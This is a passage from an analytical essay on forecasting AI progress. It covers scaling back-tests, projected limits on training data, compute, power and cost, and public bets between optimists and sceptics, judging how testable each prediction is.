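A back-test takes little effort and gives many results at once. Owen could check hundreds of predictions without waiting for a new model. The forecast for January 2026, by contrast, produced three usable outcomes, all of which depended on the same few companies' models.

The weakness of a back-test is that its designer already has the answers or could look them up. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on the same 38 models. Even if all six were equally good, one would come out ahead by luck, so the winner's error of 0.082 is probably slightly too low. The method they used for their real forecasts had a back-test error of 9.5 points, and its forecasts on the two percentage benchmarks had a root-mean-square error of about 12. A decline in accuracy is expected, but two results can't establish one. The forecasts also looked almost a year ahead,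 while the back-test covered shorter periods, some only two months long.

The choice of benchmarks also makes back-test results look better. Researchers can only back-test on benchmarks that people kept using, and people tend to keep using those on which models are visibly improving. Finnveden noticed this in his own data, where the categories looked alike partly because OpenAI had selected tasks of suitable difficulty for its models. A forecaster who names a benchmark in advance risks scores staying at chance level or developers losing interest in it.

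A back-test also uses inputs that a real forecaster has to guess. Owen used each hidden model's known compute, but in 2020 nobody knew how much compute developers would use in 2023 or how efficiently they would use it. Back-tests on models from before late 2024 also leave out the later shift to reasoning models.

Ruan and colleagues reduced the first of these problems by publishing the functional forms of their curves in May 2024, then checking them on models collected up to 1 September. These included Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, so the shape of the curve could not have been chosen to suit that model. Fixing the constants in advance as well would be stricter, since a sigmoid with adjustable constants can closely fit many different results. By contrast, OpenAI says it fixed a number in advance for GPT-4's HumanEval forecast, but outsiders only saw it afterwards.

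## Dated ceilings on model size, data, compute and money

Forecasters who predict what a larger model will do assume that someone can build it. Some have instead asked when developers will run out of the text, chips, electricity or money they need, and several have published a date or an amount.

### Where demand meets supply

The usual method is to estimate how much of an input the largest training runs use and how fast that use is growing, make the same two estimates for the supply, and find where the curves cross. If supply is now S times demand, demand grows by a factor g each year and supply by a factor h, the curves cross after

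$$t = \frac{\ln S}{\ln(g/h)}\ \text{years}$$

Suppose supply is 100 times demand and stays constant, while demand quadruples each year. Demand reaches supply after 3.3 years. If the forecaster has underestimated supply by a factor of ten, the true date is only 1.7 years later. But if demand only doubles each year, the wait doubles to 6.6 years. When demand grows this fast, a rough estimate of supply is good enough, and the main risk is assuming that the growth will continue.

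A crossing of this kind supports the claim that scaling will become unaffordable or impossible to carry out, which is different from the claim that scaling will stop working. Even if loss follows a power law exactly, the next improvement can require a training run that costs more than anyone will pay. It is also possible that a run a company can easily afford might bring no gain. If somebody pays for a run, that refutes a prediction that nobody could, however the model performs. Only the results of training can show whether scaling has stopped working.

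### The price of a lower error rate

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues calculated what such improvements would cost. They collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks and fitted curves relating error rates to compute. Their best-documented case was ImageNet, a test in which models classify photographs.

In theory, prediction error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. If the model has more parameters than there are training examples, as was common in image recognition, it also has to grow in step with the data. Compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, so halving the error then takes at least 16 times the compute. Published results needed far more compute than this theoretical minimum. Measured by the hardware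 used in training, compute on ImageNet grew as roughly the 14th power of the improvement, so halving the error took about 16,000 times the compute.

A power law and an exponential curve fitted the data about equally well. Extended to lower error rates, they gave these figures (converted here from billions of operations to FLOP):

| ImageNet error rate | Compute, power law | Cost, power law | Compute, exponential | Cost, exponential |
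|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (best in 2020) | 10²³ | $10⁶ | 10²³ | $10⁶ |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | $10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | $10¹⁹ |
| 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | 10¹²⁹ | $10¹¹² |

At 1% error, two curves that agree on the existing data differ by a factor of 10⁹² in the compute they predict. The prediction also depends heavily on the exponent. A separate analysis, based on the compute for a single pass through the network, gave an exponent of 9, with a 95% range from 7 to 13.9. If training compute followed that exponent, reaching 5% error would take about 1,800 times the compute of 2020 instead of 100,000 times, and would cost about $2 billion instead of $100 billion.

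Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to spend these sums. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends" and would need far more efficient methods. That condition makes the prediction hard to refute. If a model reached 5% error with 10²⁵ FLOP, the fitted curve would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of 1,000, but the researchers could reply that this was the efficiency gain they had called for.

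The paper estimates that three years of better algorithms were worth about ten times the compute, though it says this rate probably doesn't apply to the very best models. At that rate, algorithms alone would supply the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years, or by about 2035. A proper commitment would be to predict that no model using 2020's compute will reach 5% error before 2035, but the paper doesn't make that prediction. The prediction would also require a check of ImageNet's labels, because if enough of them are wrong, no budget will bring the error down to 1%.

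### A training run that costs more than the US economy

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave dates for limits on scaling. They started from a trend OpenAI published in 2018, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. They priced this compute at the rates for renting Google's processors and projected the trend forward.

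On this trend, a run at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaFLOP-days and cost more than $450 million. A single run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027. A separate calculation gave December 2025 as the month when one model would need every processor in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by 12 months, to December 2026, as the formula above implies for such rapid growth.

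Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. They suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaFLOP-days when the trend implied 20,000. The trend did break as they predicted, and by outside estimates GPT-4 used about 80 times less compute than it implied for a model released in March 2023. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 1,000 times less than the trend implied for mid-2024. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slower growth in this decade than in the 2010s.

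The success is weak evidence about scaling, though, because optimists and sceptics both expected the trend to break before a company spent the whole output of the United States on one model. The useful question was how fast compute would grow afterwards. Lohn and Musser expected growth to continue at a lower rate, but gave no number. They also thought that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage", which looks less accurate. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 used over 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 had four years earlier.

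Their third obstacle was coordination. Models had become too large for one processor, and some experts doubted that developers could spread training much further. The largest system they described used 4,480 processors. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 newer, faster ones.

Spending has kept growing too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its research on the subject, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. This spending covers far more than one training run and is still well below 1% of US output.

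### When the text runs out

Researchers at Epoch AI have published two sets of dates for when training text would run out. The original version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) distinguished high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and carefully selected web pages, from everything else people write online. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words, growing by 4% to 5% a year. The largest training dataset had about 2 trillion words, and such datasets were doubling in size every 16 months.

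They projected demand in two ways. One extended the past growth of datasets. The other projected how much compute developers would have and used Hoffmann's result to work out the best amount of text for it. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* gives the resulting dates. The last row of the table comes from the revised estimate by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*:

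| Forecast | Estimated stock | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text, from past growth | 9 trillion words | mid-2024 | mid-2023 to late 2025 (90%) |
| 2022, high-quality text, from compute | 9 trillion words | early 2024 | early 2023 to early 2025 (90%) |
| 2022, low-quality text, from past growth | 740 trillion words | 2032 | 2028 to 2039 (90%) |
| 2022, low-quality text, from compute | 740 trillion words | 2040 | 2034 to 2048 (90%) |
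| 2024, usable public text | 300 trillion tokens | 2028 | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

The revision came out in June 2024, almost exactly on the median date of the old forecast for high-quality text. Readers could reasonably suspect that the researchers changed the date because the old forecast was about to fail.

They raised the estimate for two reasons. Experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. Experiments had also shown that models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. Applied to the starting figure of about 10 trillion tokens, these factors give 100 to 250 trillion, close to the new central estimate.

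Other groups published both findings in 2023, and either could have turned out differently. The new forecast also has its own number and range, so it too can fail, which makes it a genuine correction. The 2022 forecast should still stay on the record as a miss. It listed better filtering among the things that could prove it wrong, yet its 90% ranges for high-quality text were only about two years wide. The ranges covered uncertainty within the model but left out much of the uncertainty about what counts as usable text.

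The old forecast was roughly right about when training datasets would reach its estimated limit, but the estimate itself was wrong. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At 0.8 words per token, that is 12 trillion words, more than the 2022 estimate of the whole high-quality stock.

People also kept repeating the old dates after the forecasters who set them had stopped believing them. In April 2024, a Stanford study drew headlines by repeating that text could run out that year. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that the study's leader no longer expected companies to feel a real shortage before the end of the decade.

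### What the 2028 date would test

The calculation behind the 2028 date is short. Compute is about 6ND, and in Hoffmann's recipe the number of tokens D is about 20 times the number of parameters N. Substituting N = D/20 gives

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the stock that Villalobos and colleagues project for 2028. Developers often train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to run. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is five times higher, the text runs out in 2027, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With a ratio 100 times higher, the projected date was 2025.

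The forecast's range, 2026 to 2032, has only just begun, so it can't be scored yet. Scoring will be hard if companies keep their datasets secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The forecast also assumes that current trends continue. If developers switch to other kinds of data in 2027, the stock of text may never run out, and scorers would have to decide whether that voids the forecast or refutes it. A stricter version would predict that by the end of 2032 some developer will have trained a model on at least 300 trillion tokens of human text, counting repeats.

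Even a correct forecast would be weak evidence about whether models stop improving. Developers can still add parameters when text is fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be equivalent to up to about 100 times more compute before the gains level off at the plateau in Hoffmann's formula. A shortage of data could thus make scaling impractical first and then stop it from working. With Hoffmann's published constants, the data penalty at 300 trillion tokens is about 0.04, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla.

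Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage of human-written text by using model-generated text, data other than text, and more efficient training. Paying people to write is the least promising option. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social networks might delay the shortage by about a year and a half, if companies could legally use them.

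The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the question of when data will run out. On their site AI Snake Oil, they argued in 2024 that developers can always get more data, but at a rising cost. They thought companies were already using everything readily available, and estimated that the usable speech on YouTube came to much less than 15 trillion tokens. If they are right, forecasters should predict a price, such as the cost of the next trillion useful tokens, instead of a date. Nobody seems to have published such a forecast.

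### The largest run possible by 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* looked at several inputs together and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 5,000 times Llama 3.1's compute. The ranges for each input are wide:

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
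| Electricity across US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent to 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images, video and audio | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing signals | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row reflects the fact that a model has to take its training steps in order. Developers can process more text in parallel at each step, but beyond some point this no longer speeds up learning.

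Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. Llama 3.1's 16,000 processors needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A training run with 5,000 times the compute would need 135 gigawatts, more than a tenth of US generating capacity, if efficiency and training time stayed the same. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, low-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

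By the square-root formula above, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, over twice the stock of text projected for 2028. Epoch AI assumed that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data, which would be just enough. However, the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* concluded that existing stocks of images and video were too small to prevent a shortage.

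So far the hardware is roughly on schedule. For training compute to grow fourfold each year while runs get 20% longer each year, computing capacity has to grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Epoch AI reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about the same rate. The total computing power of all AI chips sold has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If both trends continue, the largest data centre will take a growing share of the world's new chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

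A claim that a training run is feasible is hard to refute, because it may be correct even if nobody attempts the run. Epoch AI left open whether companies would want to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. The upper limits are easier to test, since a run of 10³¹ FLOP in 2030 would prove the limits on electricity and chips wrong. A forecaster could test the central estimate before 2030 by committing to the trend itself. Multiplying Llama 3.1's training compute by four each year gives about 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ at the end of 2028.

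Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, comes closer to an ordinary prediction by saying that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will "likely continue to 2030". It lists changes in investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

### PaLM as the largest dense model

A ceiling can also come from developers' choices. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 outlook for the next two years, Gwern predicted that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be the "high-water mark" for the parameter count of dense models. Gwern reasoned that Hoffmann's results would lead developers to train models of that size or smaller on far more text.

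This is a good commitment in most respects, because it has a clear number and a single counterexample would refute it. *52B to 1T* (2024) describes such a counterexample, Tele-FLM-1T, an openly released dense model with about 1 trillion parameters. Two better-known dense models, Nvidia's Nemotron (340 billion parameters) and the largest Llama 3.1 (405 billion), are smaller than PaLM. Kimi K2 is larger than PaLM but doesn't count because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Gwern later added verdicts to many predictions in the essay, but not to this one.

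The prediction has therefore failed as Gwern worded it. He could defend it only by limiting it to the two years his outlook covered, which ended in mid-2024, and a judge would then have to check whether Tele-FLM-1T came out before then. Outsiders can't check the narrower claim that the leading companies would build no larger dense model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their best models. Any of them could have been selling a dense model with a trillion parameters for years.

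Gwern's reason also stopped applying once training runs passed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute for which PaLM's size is the best choice at 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's rule recommends a smaller model only below that threshold. Llama 3.1 used slightly more compute, and the rule would have given it about 580 billion parameters. For the run that Epoch AI thinks feasible by 2030, the rule gives a dense model of 41 trillion parameters. If the leading developers keep their dense models below PaLM's size, it will be because they prefer mixture-of-experts models or smaller models trained for longer, and neither preference follows from Hoffmann's rule alone.

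### Whether buyers want larger models

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that cost had become a greater obstacle to using AI than lack of ability, especially in products that call a model tens or hundreds of times to finish one task. Larger models cost more to run, so building them looked like poor business even if they gained new abilities.

Because model sizes were undisclosed, Narayanan and Kapoor used prices as a rough substitute. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and performed better, and Google's models showed the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor expected training compute to keep growing, because a smaller model needs more training to reach the same level of performance. Meta, for example, used 20 times more compute to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 than the original 7-billion-parameter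 Llama.

This is a prediction about parameter counts, so larger training budgets don't count against it. Falling prices are only moderate support, since prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. The argument would be refuted if leading companies repeatedly replaced their main models with larger ones and customers chose them over cheaper alternatives. A numerical version could count as failed if, within a stated three-year period, at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each earned most of their model revenue from a model that used more parameters per token than its predecessor. The companies would have to disclose the revenue and parameter figures or show them to an auditor.

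The record size for open models nearly tripled in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, which fits the argument poorly. But that record counts total parameters, and the cost of running a mixture-of-experts model depends mainly on the fraction of its parameters it uses for each token.

Elsewhere in the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said that there might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or that scaling might already be over. No result could contradict that, but they had a reason for not being more precise. Processor clock speeds and airliner speeds both stopped rising when manufacturers decided that going faster wasn't worth the cost, and nothing in the earlier trends showed that this was coming. A forecast of when demand will exceed supply can't predict such a decision, because it assumes that buyers will keep wanting more.

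### Predictions of slower growth

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra a year later in a post of the same name. The 2026 entries in *AI scaling* include no estimate of its training compute, so the prediction is still unscored. An estimate might still leave doubt. If the estimate for GPT-6 were three times the estimate for GPT-4.5, and each had a typical error of a factor of two, the chance that GPT-6 used more compute would be about 87%. The judge would also have to decide whether to count compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating training data.

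The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about his series on AI and compute. The phrase gives a starting date but no quantity or rate. If it refers to training compute, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes one possible cause. A laboratory can rent $30 million worth of processors almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and a very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years.

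If a company orders ten times more capacity only after the previous order has arrived, and each order takes two and a half years, its capacity multiplies by about 2.5 each year. Companies can grow faster by ordering before they have seen the results of the previous step, but they run a greater risk of wasting money.

Ord's expectation could then be tested against the existing growth rate of about four times a year. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, growth of four times a year would multiply the compute used in the largest training run by 64, and growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply it by about 16. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 32, so the prediction of slowing would fail if the largest run at the end of 2029 used more than 32 times the compute of the largest at the end of 2026.

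But if each compute estimate is typically off by a factor of two, this test would be wrong about 24% of the time. Extending it to five years, with a threshold of about 320, would reduce that to 12%. A forecaster who wants an answer sooner could use a quantity that outsiders can measure more accurately, such as the computing power of all AI chips sold.

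## Public bets and named challenges

Ord's prediction of slower growth names no rate. An opponent with money at stake would have had reason to press him for one, because both sides of a bet want to know exactly which result would make them pay. Before they agree to bet, they have to settle on a threshold, a date and a judge. Since 2022, several well-known optimists and sceptics have bet on AI progress in public or challenged others to do so, and some of the losers have already paid.

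### What the odds reveal

The odds limit what each side can sensibly believe. Someone who risks an amount a to win an amount b breaks even if their chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

A bet with equal stakes breaks even at a 50% chance of winning. A person who accepts it presumably thinks their chance is higher, but the bet doesn't show how much higher, so it is a less precise statement of belief than a published probability, which anyone can turn into a Brier score. Small stakes also make a bet weaker evidence of what someone believes. Losing $100 hurts most professionals less than the embarrassment of being wrong, and someone who wants to make a point may accept odds that they would refuse if their savings were at stake.

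Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. That December, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even when

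$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac{10}{11}\approx 91\%$$

Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even on average, so he could have accepted these terms while thinking that Brundage was probably right. According to an update to the announcement, readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,300. Either he thought his chances were much better than the forecasters did, or he was willing to accept that expected loss to test his views publicly.

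Each man may be risking less than his full stake, because both pledged to donate their sums whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 either way, and the result only decides who picks the charity. If both would have made these donations without the bet, the break-even figure is still 91%, but each man risks only the difference in value between his favourite charity and the other's. That difference could be very small if they care about similar causes.

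### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Most of the tasks combine something that anyone can count with something that the judges have to decide:

| Task | Measurable part | Part that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Invented events or spoilers in a summary | Whether the system grasps motives and knows when to laugh |
| Read a new novel and answer questions | Share of questions answered correctly | Whether the answers go beyond the literal text |
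| Write short biographies and obituaries | Number of false statements | Whether they match the quality of the New York Times |
| Learn almost any new video game | Time taken, puzzles solved | Which games, and what counts as the basics |
| Write legal briefs | Number of invented cases | Whether they are cogent and persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length, number of faults found | What counts as "reliably" |
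| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | None | Everything |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None | Everything |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | None | Everything |
| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | 20 papers out of 20 | Which papers |

Only the last task has a complete numerical threshold, which the bettors added in an amendment. The task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected, the bettors limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or that need only a limited amount of further reading, but they left that limit "TBA". The threshold is strict, since a system that handles 95% of such papers would get all twenty right only 36% of the time.

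Both men must accept the judges, who have wide discretion to decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost per task, roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. This prevents Brundage from losing merely because a task has no commercial value, but the judges may have to rule on something that no system has done. The systems can have some tailoring to each task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

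Brundage needs eight tasks to win, and only seven have a measurable part. He therefore needs AI to produce at least one of the other three: a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. If the seven are certain and the three are independent and equally likely, he needs a 55% chance on each to have a 91% chance of winning. If the three would all succeed or fail together, he needs a 91% chance that they succeed. If AI fails at one of the seven easier tasks, he needs two of the three.

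A win for Marcus would be weak evidence that AI had stalled. If a system could do the first six tasks and formalise proofs, it would be more capable than almost any person, but Marcus would still win the bet. One reader commented under the announcement that the hardest tasks go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. A win for Brundage would be more informative, since both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

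By October 2026, neither man appears to have claimed that any of the ten tasks was complete. *2025 in AI predictions* records an interim forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. This standard is stricter than the bet's, because the bet allows different systems to complete different tasks.

### Offers that nobody accepted

Four of the ten tasks date from an earlier challenge. In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against him, and others increased the pool to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) listed five tasks: the film, the novel, the code, the proofs, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI would have to master at least three. The later bet dropped cooking so that it wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

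The 2022 terms were much more favorable to an optimist. The copy of the Metaculus page that showed a 17% chance of Brundage winning also showed a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's "proposed AI achievements" would happen before 2030. That question appears to use the 2022 list. If so, forecasters expected Marcus to lose on the 2022 terms but win against Brundage, although his view of AI had hardly changed.

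Musk didn't reply to the offer in the days before Wadhwa and Marcus published their article. In 2024 he predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, after an investor raised the stake to $10 million. "2025 in AI predictions" rates Musk's forecast as mostly false but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. A bet on Musk's wording would also have needed a list of tasks on which to compare AI with humans.

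An offer that nobody accepts still shows that the challenger is willing to risk money, but a refusal shows much less about the other side's confidence. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for Musk, so he had little to gain from accepting even if he was sure of winning.

### A ceiling at 80%

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, an executive at the AI company DeepMind, declared that AI was now all about scale and that the game was over. In an essay later that year, Marcus also suggested three ways scaling might fail: developers could run out of data, they could run out of compute, or some important task might not improve with scale.

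For compute, he cited an estimate from a manuscript he was contributing to, that scaling models up to master BIG-Bench would take just over a quarter of US electricity consumption in 2022. A year later, Owen forecast that models would pass the human level on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one and a half times the compute of Llama 3.1. That implies thousands of times less electricity than the manuscript estimated. The manuscript may have assumed a higher score, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

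Marcus's example of a task on which performance might not improve with scale came from a test of implied meaning by Ruis and colleagues. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the reply implies no. The best model scored 80.6%, and most models barely improved with size. Marcus wrote that a permanent ceiling of about 80% on even one such task "might spell game over for scaling", because nobody could trust a system that handled grammar but failed to identify what people meant.

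A single best score can't establish a ceiling, since S-shaped curves with very different limits can fit the same early results. Flat scores across several model sizes are better evidence of a limit, but only for the sizes and training methods that Ruis and colleagues tested.

The essay also gives no date or model size, and Marcus explains what a ceiling would mean without committing to a prediction that it will hold. He could have predicted, for example, that no model released before 2026 would exceed 85% on the original questions. He would also have had to rule out replacing them with harder ones. Ruis had told him that it was easy to imagine a more complex version on which models would do worse, so a sceptic could have moved to that version after a model passed the original.

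He has since defended a broader claim. In an exchange on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who appears to be Marcus says that his main point in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations (confident false statements) or reasoning, and that this still seems true. The other person points out that models now correctly answer the examples he once used against GPT-2. Both can be right, because a model can pass every old example and still make things up. The old examples had definite right answers, but no one can test the broader claim until it includes an error rate.

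### Seven events before 2026

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu lost a bet on the sceptical side. (Besiroglu later led the re-fit of Hoffmann's loss formula.) In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance at more than 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026. They offered even odds for that date, or 3 to 1 in their favour for 2030. Barnett later reviewed each threshold:

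| Event | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing earns 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ FLOP, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Compute was doubling every six months, fast enough to lose |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
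| Over 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer each | Wrong programs could pass its checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Still a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive further than that in a lifetime |

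The second event combined two very different thresholds. At the price Finnveden used in 2020, $1 billion buys about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times less than the other threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP. In practice only the dollar threshold mattered, so the event tested how much companies would spend, regardless of what the resulting model could do.

Barnett and Besiroglu also needed nearly all of the seven events not to happen. If each event independently had a 25% chance, the pair had a 44% chance of winning. If a single breakthrough would have caused all seven, their chance would have been 75%. Someone who judges each event separately and finds it unlikely can easily overlook the pair's risk of losing.

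Two people took the bet. A reader, Tomás B., bet $500 against $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 against $500 for 2030. Barnett said straight away that he expected to lose the second bet, but taking it was rational because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Someone who knew only that he had bet against the seven events would have misread his forecast.

Other readers argued that the offer didn't contradict the post it was answering. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept a bet that requires a 50% or 75% chance of winning. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be near should consider them much more likely than 30%. That is reasonable, but it depends on how much more likely, and his critics didn't think the figure had to reach 70%. The small number of people who accepted the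 offer is therefore weak evidence of how many believed the original post.

Bets about catastrophe have another problem, because a winner who is dead can't use the money. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky at the start. Yudkowsky pays Caplan his winnings if the world is still here on 1 January 2030.

### Conceding before the deadline

Barnett began to change his mind within months, after a large improvement on MATH. He had relied on descriptions of the test as very difficult, but when he downloaded the problems, he found that ordinary calculation software could solve many of them. The previous best score of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so it mostly showed that nobody had tried a better model. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. By November 2022 he expected to lose. He conceded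 on 16 March 2023, Besiroglu followed on 23 December, and both paid.

They deserve credit for paying two to three years early, but a concession only records a change of opinion. When he paid, Barnett didn't believe he had technically lost. Anyone compiling a record of forecasts should therefore enter the concession on its date and still check the seven events at the deadline. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a play-money market on the original terms, gave them an 8% chance of winning in February 2025. Two events were enough for them to lose, and about three years after the offer, one reader judged that all the benchmark and mathematics events had happened, but not the robot or self-driving events.

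Barnett said the lesson was more that MATH had turned out to be surprisingly easy than that language models had turned out to be surprisingly good at mathematics. When a reader told him that he should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029, Barnett answered that it depended on the definition. His median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for a system that does very well on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms human life.

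He had already made this point in the original discussion, where he said there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. However, he had also said that the seven tasks would be very easy for any system a few steps from AGI. Given both views, failure on the tasks would have counted strongly against short timelines, while success would have counted only weakly in their favour, so the bet tested his opponents' position much better than his own.

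### Five pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander made a smaller bet in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox he was holding. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this. Vitor thought that a true solution might require human-level AI, and added that Alexander had once predicted language models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. (PaLM, the record dense model that year, had 540 billion.)

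Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each of five descriptions:

- a stained-glass library scene in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
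- a 3D image of a fox wearing lipstick, in the arms of an astronaut in space
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win $100 if at least one image was correct in every detail for three of the five. Gwern would settle disputes.

Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* announced that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so Alexander had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a doubtful robot farmer partly because it was wearing a little hat. In 2022 he described the switch to robots as a demand that wasn't in the original bet, but in 2025 he wrote that the bettors had agreed to it.

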